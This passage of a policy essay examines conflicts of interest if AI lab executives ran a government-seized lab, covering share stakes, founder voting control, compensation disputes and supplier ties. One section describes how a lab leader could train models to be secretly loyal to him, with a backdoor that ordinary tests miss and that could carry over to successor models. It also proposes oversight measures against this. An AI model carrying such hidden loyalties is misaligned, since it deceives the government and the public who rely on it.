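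These experiments don't justify secrecy, because they tested disclosure only as a warning to the listener. In government, an ethics lawyer can also use the disclosed information to take a decision away from the official, which would prevent the biased advice instead of relying on someone to discount it.

### Do strict rules drive away able people?

Donald Nelson told the Truman Committee that executives could not be expected to give up their private incomes, but he had no figures on how many would refuse. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes a modern version of his worry, that limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving could keep talented people out of government. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors estimated that tighter limits would reduce the number of people willing to work for the government by only 0.14 percent, according to Drexel LeBow.

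This is better evidence than Nelson had, but it does not refute him. The estimate covers federal employees in general, most of whom have much less to lose than a company president. It also concerns limits on later jobs, not a requirement to resign or sell shares before starting. A small average loss could be serious if the 140 people included the few who knew how to run a particular kind of plant.

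Low pay can drive people out of government even without strict rules. After about two years, a patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at as much as $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann call this gap one of the main reasons so many examiners leave. A government that tightens its ethics rules might therefore keep more people by raising salaries at the same time.

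McAdoo's experience supports the same conclusion. He filled his posts despite the severance rule, but he paid his managers well. He did not ask them to sell their shares, so his success does not show how many would have agreed to do so.

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding from their results that the government should ban examiners from joining law firms. A ban might discourage talented people from becoming examiners. It might also reduce examiners' effort, if they work harder to impress future employers. The patent records could not show whether the harm from leniency was larger than these benefits of letting examiners join law firms.

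The effect of divestiture is harder to measure. Charles Wilson agreed to sell his General Motors stock in 1953 and became Secretary of Defense, but many people who refuse such terms never become nominees, so there may be no public record of their refusal. Researchers would need the White House's records of private approaches to candidates.

The argument for loose rules also assumes that people with industry experience do the job better. Companies clearly value government experience too. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), Asaf Eckstein and two students found that 495 of 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies, or 7.7 percent, had worked in government, and that 298 of the 500 companies had at least one such person. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) reports that when financial companies hired former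 regulators, their shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent compared with their industry.

These figures don't show whether former officials are skilled or merely well connected. Only 128 of the 495 former officials in Eckstein's study had moved to a company in the same sector they had dealt with in government, which suggests that companies wanted more than inside contacts. He and his co-authors argue that rules should depend on the agency and the job. Many of the 495 came from the military and the Federal Reserve, while few or none came from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Trade Commission.

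Research on whether company executives make better public managers is much scarcer. The strongest support comes from cases such as DuPont, whose engineers insisted on the spare reactor tubes that later saved plutonium production. DuPont provided this expertise as a contractor and did not lend its executives to the government as officials. The case shows that the government needed industry's expertise, but not that it needed looser ethics rules to get it.

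### From regulators and buyers to managers

These studies apply most directly to officials who divide benefits among companies, as many dollar-a-year men did. Deciding which factory gets scarce steel is much like choosing between defense contractors. If investors expect a company to gain when its executive joins the Pentagon, they would have reason to expect the same when he joins a priorities board.

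The decisions a manager makes in running a seized business affect one another. A new yard changed which trains a federal railroad manager could run, and therefore which repairs were urgent. This makes it hard for a researcher to isolate one decision and compare it with thousands of similar ones, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did.

However, a manager's results are easier to see than a patent examiner's. Far more people notice when the trains stop than when an examiner approves a weak patent. A manager who wants to return to his company therefore has good reason to work hard for the government on daily production, because a failure would embarrass him in front of both employers.

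Output figures would not show whether he had favored his company in decisions whose effects would outlast federal control, such as the choice of new equipment. The patent study gives some reason to worry about such decisions, since the examiners favored firms that had not yet offered them jobs, and a manager on leave from his company has a much clearer idea of who his next employer will be than they did.

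The Geithner study probably applies better than the Cheney study to a sudden government takeover, because officials would have to fill posts within days and would naturally call people they knew. Alfred Smith did this in 1918, when he staffed much of his region from the New York Central. A rule that covered only Smith's own company ties would not have affected those appointments.

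## Whether AI executives could run a federal lab without divided loyalty

If the government took over an AI lab at short notice, it would probably ask the lab's own leaders to keep running it, so their financial ties would matter a great deal. In October 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, filed to sell shares to the public and had to disclose what its founders own.

### Shares and votes

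Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that each of them, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, held about 240 million shares on September 30, or about 1.4 percent of the company.

The value of his stake depends on which share price one uses. Anthropic sold shares privately in the spring for the equivalent of $58.90 each. Public trading began on November 19. The later prices below come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

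| Price per share | Amodei's stake | Effect of a 1 percent change |
|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (private sale, spring) | $14.2 billion | $142 million |
| $83.00 (public offering) | $20.0 billion | $200 million |
| $95.00 (first afternoon, approximate) | $22.9 billion | $229 million |
| $114.99 (first-day high) | $27.7 billion | $277 million |

These values are slightly too high, because the share count includes about 2.2 million options that Amodei would have to pay to exercise.

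The count also includes 639,500 stock units that were due to vest, or become his, within 60 days. At $95 a share, they were worth about $61 million. An employee who quits usually loses any unvested stock. A founder with $23 billion in shares could afford that loss, but a researcher who joined last year might own little besides unvested stock.

The founders also have unusual voting power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. The share belongs to a company whose only members are the seven co-founders. A separate trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

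After a close reading of the original filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left. If several founders resigned to join the government, their colleagues could therefore lose control of the company, which gives founders a reason besides pay to stay. A severance rule for AI executives would also need to cover the special share, since a founder could in principle give up his job and board seat and still help decide how to vote it.

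### What one decision could be worth

If a lab chief kept $1 billion of stock in the company he runs while in office, a decision that changed the company's value by 1 percent would gain or lose him $10 million, assuming his shares moved in line with the company. A cabinet secretary, whose official salary is about $250,000 a year, would take about 40 years to earn that much.

Few decisions would change the value of a very large company by 1 percent. At $95 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion, so a 1 percent change would be $16 billion. But for someone with a stake as large as Amodei's, even a 0.01 percent change would be worth $2.3 million, or about nine years of a cabinet secretary's pay.

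A lab chief could easily face decisions on that scale. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $5.7 billion a month. If the government wanted half of the lab's computers for a month of defense research, and revenue fell by half, the company would lose about $2.8 billion in sales. The lab chief might object for a good reason, such as hospitals that relied on the service, but nobody could tell how much his shares had influenced him.

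The incentive is stronger when an executive owns more of the company. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta, according to Porcaro (2026) in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*. He gains about $130 million for every $1 billion that a decision adds to Meta's value, while an Anthropic co-founder gains about $14 million from the same increase in Anthropic's value.

### Promises to give the money away

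Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which reduces the conflict of interest, but by less than it might seem. If Amodei planned to give away 80 percent, for example, a 1 percent rise in the share price would still add about $46 million to the part he kept. He might also want the money he would give away to grow so that the causes he cares about would receive more, and a person can feel better about protecting money meant for charity than about protecting his own.

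Amodei has already given 4.6 million shares, worth about $437 million at $95 a share, to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He no longer owns these shares, but Lichtenberg notes that he still votes them. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

An official must count the interests of any organization he directs as his own, so a founder could give away all his shares and still have a conflict if he sat on the board of a foundation that held them. OpenAI's leaders could have a similar problem because the nonprofit that controls the company owns 26 percent of its stock.

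A founder who intends to keep his promise could donate his stock before taking office to a charity in which he has no role, and the charity could sell it. Donors in the United States generally pay no capital gains tax on shares they give to a public charity, so this would often cost him less than selling the shares and donating the money.

### Suppliers and other investments

AI labs depend on a few companies for chips and data centers. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that Anthropic's October filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. By November, Rijo put the company's total computing commitments at $895.4 billion. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, put the federal government's whole research and development portfolio at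 $200 billion.

Someone would have to decide which of these commitments a federal lab should keep. If tough bargaining reduced them by 5 percent, the government would save about $45 billion. Even after selling his shares, a lab chief who hoped to return to private business might not want to bargain that hard, because he would need the same suppliers later.

Suppliers can also be investors. Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic, holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic stock. A lab chief from Anthropic who cut payments to Amazon would be hurting one of his company's main backers, which might then be less willing to fund his next venture.

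A company's securities filing covers what its leaders own in that company, but not their stakes in its rivals. AI researchers often move between labs and may keep stock from previous employers. A government would need to ask every senior appointee for a full list of investments, as it already does for ordinary officials. Otherwise a lab chief could sell his stock in the seized company and still gain from decisions that helped a competitor.

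### How much to pay the owners

A takeover also creates a conflict that an ordinary official rarely faces. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property that it takes. If the lab chief still owns shares, he works for the buyer and is also one of the sellers.

Suppose he owns 1 percent of a company that the government's experts value at $100 billion, while the owners argue for $120 billion. If the owners win, he receives $1.2 billion instead of $1 billion, and taxpayers pay an extra $20 billion. His $200 million gain equals that from twenty of the 1 percent decisions in the earlier example, and it comes from a single dispute in which he would be an expert witness.

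The executive would know better than anyone how good the next model was and how quickly customers were signing up. He could help the owners without lying, because most founders are optimistic about their companies, and an honest but optimistic forecast could be worth billions of dollars.

The railroads' fixed rent avoided much of this problem because it was based on past earnings, but that would be difficult with a company growing as fast as an AI lab. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic grew 45 percent in the third quarter, which he thought was disappointing. An average of the past three years would treat the company as a fraction of its present size, so its owners would insist on using forecasts.

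The stock market now provides a price for Anthropic that does not come from the lab chief, which the government did not have while the company was private. But that price is only a rough guide. Anthropic had roughly 17 billion shares, so a one-dollar difference in the share price would change the cost of buying the whole company by about $17 billion. The gap between the offering price and the first-day high comes to about $540 billion. Rumors of a takeover would move the price again, and the owners could demand a premium like the one a private buyer would pay for control.

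Porcaro suggests that the government could avoid most of the cost by seizing only the founders' special share and the trust's shares. These control the company but have no claim on its profits, so the government might pay far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking. He acknowledges that the approach would be novel and a court might be skeptical.

This arrangement would give a founder in government the worst conflict of interest. He could seek payment for his part in the special share while keeping his 240 million ordinary shares, whose price would depend on how he ran the lab. Porcaro also thinks the other shareholders would have a weaker claim to compensation if the government kept running the business much as before. A government that wanted to save money would therefore have a reason not to change the commercial business or replace its managers.

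The simplest protection is to settle the price before hiring anyone who owns shares. If that would take too long, the government could fix the valuation date by law and have outside experts value the company. The lab chief would have to give them information but could not negotiate for either side. Once he had received a final payment, he would have no further interest in the price. A temporary takeover is harder because the owners get the company back and gain from anything the lab chief did to raise its value.

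### What selling shares would not change

Even if a lab chief had sold all his stock and the government had settled with the owners, he might still learn valuable secrets about his old rivals. If the government controlled several labs, he could see their unreleased models and training methods. In 1918, Alfred Smith could study the Pennsylvania Railroad but could not take its tracks back to the New York Central, whereas an AI researcher can remember a training method and use it at his next job.

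Many of these secrets would not stay valuable for long. Schneier and Sanders point out that advanced models lose much of their value within months, when newer ones appear. If the lab chief had to wait a year before joining another lab, most of what he knew about particular models would be out of date.

A better research method would stay useful for longer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company warned investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. A lab chief who saw how a rival had done this would learn what his old company most needed to know.

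The lab chief might hope to return to that company, or he might start another, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Even a permanent government takeover would therefore leave an ambitious executive with private opportunities. Investors would probably be willing to back someone who had run a federal lab, so he would have reason to impress them while still in office.

Personal rivalries could also affect his judgment. Schneier and Sanders describe how OpenAI's founders, and later Anthropic's, feared what other companies would do with the technology and thought their own lab could be trusted with it. If the government merged several labs under one of these founders, he would have to decide which models and research teams to keep. He might reject another lab's work for good reasons, but its staff would suspect an old grudge, as the Pennsylvania's officers did when they had to take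 orders from Smith. Appointing someone who had no part in these rivalries would help, but most people at the top of such a small industry have a history with the others.

A lab chief would also bring his company's view of AI risk. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its position on safety may provoke a "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Yet Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will take most steps to slow development only if the rest of the industry does the same.

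These positions are consistent for someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that less careful companies would get ahead if Anthropic slowed down alone. That belief may be correct and sincerely held, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep growing. Federal control would offer a partial test, because a government that ran all the leading American labs could slow them together. A lab chief who still wanted to move quickly would need another reason, such as competition from China.

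People at the same company can also disagree about what the danger requires. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, mentions Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and still works there. Jacob Coxon left the company because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Knowing that a candidate for lab chief came from Anthropic would therefore give a government little idea of how cautious or bold they would be.

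A company's policy positions can also bias its former executives. According to Ackerman, Anthropic has been promoting a draft bill under which regulators could block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Even if those limits are reasonable, a former Anthropic executive who used them to decide whether a federal model was safe to release would be applying a standard his old company wrote, and he might not think to question it.

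### AI systems with a secret loyalty

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that the leaders of an AI project could make the AI systems themselves secretly loyal to them. Such a system would seem to serve the government but would favor the leaders' interests when it mattered.

During training, when developers shape a model's behavior with examples and rewards, a lab's leader might be able to make the model secretly loyal to him. He or a few trusted staff could train it to help him in rare situations that ordinary tests would probably miss. If the lab then used that model to help build the next one, the loyalty might carry over.

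There is no public evidence that the leader of any AI company has done this. But it would be a serious risk in a government takeover, because government agencies, perhaps including the military, would use the lab's models and rely on the people who trained those models for explanations of how they work.

The usual conflict-of-interest rules would be little help. When a railroad manager resigned in 1918, his loyalties stopped affecting the railroad, but an AI executive could resign, sell his shares and leave behind a model that still favored him. He might also have trained the model before the government took control, when no federal ethics rule applied to him.

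Protection would have to come from how the lab trains and tests its models. Several people should have to approve any change to a model's training, and the lab should keep records that its chief cannot alter. Outside experts could look for hidden behavior, though finding none would not prove a model safe. The government would also need to inspect the models it inherited before giving them important work.

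These precautions should also apply to government officials. A president or agency head might want a personally loyal AI system as much as a company founder would, and a federal takeover would give him authority over the people who could build one. It could also leave fewer independent labs with experts who might notice such a system.

### Applying the rules to one lab chief

Suppose the government seizes an AI company for several years and asks its chief executive to stay. He owns $1 billion of its shares and has another $50 million in unvested stock. The company's old board still represents the owners and is negotiating their compensation.

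Under a severance rule like McAdoo's, he would resign from the company and draw only a federal salary. He could no longer represent the owners, but he would keep his $1 billion in shares and still benefit if the owners won a higher price. He would probably lose his unvested stock unless the board let him keep it, and he would then have reason to be grateful to the owners.

Severance would therefore cost recent hires more than founders, who already own most of their stock outright. This is a problem because a government might well prefer a senior researcher with a small stake to a founder with a huge one. The government could offset some of the lost stock with higher pay, as McAdoo did when he paid his railroad managers well, but few federal salaries could match what a leading AI lab offers.

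Adding a requirement to sell shares would deal with the founder's largest financial conflict, but selling would be slow. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Someone who joined the government that day might have had to keep the other 90 percent for months unless the company and its bankers made an exception.

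A quick sale by a founder could also push the price down. In its November filing, Anthropic expected existing shareholders to sell only 23.6 million shares in the public offering, and Amodei owns about ten times as many. The government could let a founder sell gradually through an independent trustee and keep him out of decisions about compensation until the sale was complete.

Tax would be less of an obstacle, because a full-time official who had to sell shares could defer the tax. The requirement to sell would mainly deter executives who expected their shares to rise a great deal. That might not be a bad result, since the executives who most want to keep their shares may also be the most likely to think about them in office.

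Letting the executive who runs a seized lab stay on a company payroll would make little sense. The government would control the company's ordinary payroll, so any private salary would have to come from the owners, who would be seeking money from the government at the time. Recusal would not help, because nearly everything the head of a lab does affects the lab's value.

That rule would suit an executive from a still-private lab who joined a board dividing scarce chips among several labs. He could stay out of decisions on his own company's requests, though he would still learn how many chips its rivals wanted. Few executives would refuse such terms, but engineers at a rival lab could reasonably object to sharing their plans with someone a competitor was paying.

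The government could instead hire the company as a contractor and leave the lab chief in his job. The contract could require him to sell or report his shares, and the government could apply the procurement rules on companies' conflicts of interest. But he would still answer to the company's board, and the company could use what it learned in its commercial products. DuPont's one-dollar fee for plutonium work was workable partly because DuPont did not want to stay in the atomic business, whereas an AI company would very much want to stay in AI.

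The government would also have less influence over an AI company than the size of its contracts might suggest. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* reports that the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's revenue now averages about $185 million a day. A company that found the government's terms too strict could turn down the work, unless the law required it to accept.

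A university or nonprofit contractor would avoid some of these problems. It could take over the lab and employ most of the same researchers, as happens when a national laboratory changes contractors. The founders would be more likely to leave, because they would lose control and the chance to earn more stock. Many researchers might stay if they cared more about working with the best colleagues and computers than about the founders.

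A waiver would let the lab chief keep his shares and make decisions that affected them. Under the ordinary test, an official would have to conclude in writing that a $1 billion stake was unlikely to affect the integrity of the chief's service, which would be hard to do honestly. The White House could argue that David Sacks's remaining cryptocurrency interests were a small part of his investments, but a founder's shares in his own lab are probably most of what he owns.

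A waiver would drive away few executives, but it could worry suppliers. The utilities in the Dixon-Yates case lost their claim because of an adviser's conflict of interest. A chip company negotiating a multibillion-dollar deal with a lab chief would therefore want to know that his waiver would survive a court challenge.

### Who would manage the labs?

The 2026 debate about public control of AI has mostly been about who should own the companies. Schneier and Sanders go further than most in describing how a public lab would work. They want the government to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if the companies fail in the financial markets. The part that develops new models would resemble a national laboratory, with oversight by Congress. A separate part would run the computers, much like a public utility.

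They oppose a golden parachute for executives and would bring pay into line with the civil service, and anyone who disliked this could leave. They do not say who would head the labs. Their comparison with the national laboratories might suggest a contractor, but their plan for government agencies and civil-service pay suggests public managers. The two jobs would be very different and have different conflict-of-interest rules.

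Two features of the plan would reduce the conflicts, though both were proposed for other reasons. First, the government would step in after the companies had failed, when the founders' shares would be worth little and unvested stock would no longer keep people from joining the federal lab. Second, if different people ran the research and the computers, the head of research would not have to negotiate with cloud and chip suppliers. The plan would do less to reduce conflicts in a sudden security crisis, when the companies might still be worth more than a trillion dollars each.

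Ackerman wants to take the companies without paying for them and thinks the Defense Production Act could allow this. He calls the industry's leaders "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers," so he presumably would not want to keep them in charge. But the same act lets the President recruit industry executives to serve without pay, and a government in a hurry might use it to hire the people Ackerman distrusts.

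The government could remove a lab chief's interest in a generous settlement by refusing to pay him for his stake, but only if the courts allowed it, which the Fifth Amendment makes doubtful. Until the courts ruled, a founder who had lost $1 billion would have a strong reason to sue. If he was also running the lab, he would be in much the same position as the steel presidents of 1952, who worked for the government while their companies fought it in court.

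In a commentary for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes both full and partial government ownership, arguing that officials would end up deciding which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. His objection would be stronger if those officials came from one of the companies. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations, which would not require the government to appoint a lab chief. But the government would still need experts to write the regulations, and many of them would have ties to the industry.

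Most proposals for the government to own shares would leave the current managers in place. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, do not completely oppose taking stock but think there are better ways to achieve the senator's goals. Sam Altman's idea, reported by Moon, is a much smaller stake of 5 percent.

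Neither stake would necessarily give the government control. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries more votes on most matters than all the ordinary shares combined. If the government owned half of the ordinary voting shares, it would have about 25 percent of the votes. If it owned 5 percent of them, it would have about 2.5 percent of the votes, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

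A shareholding could make the founders' interests and the government's too similar. If safety tests gave grounds for delaying a profitable model, the lab chief and the officials supervising him would both have a financial reason to release it.
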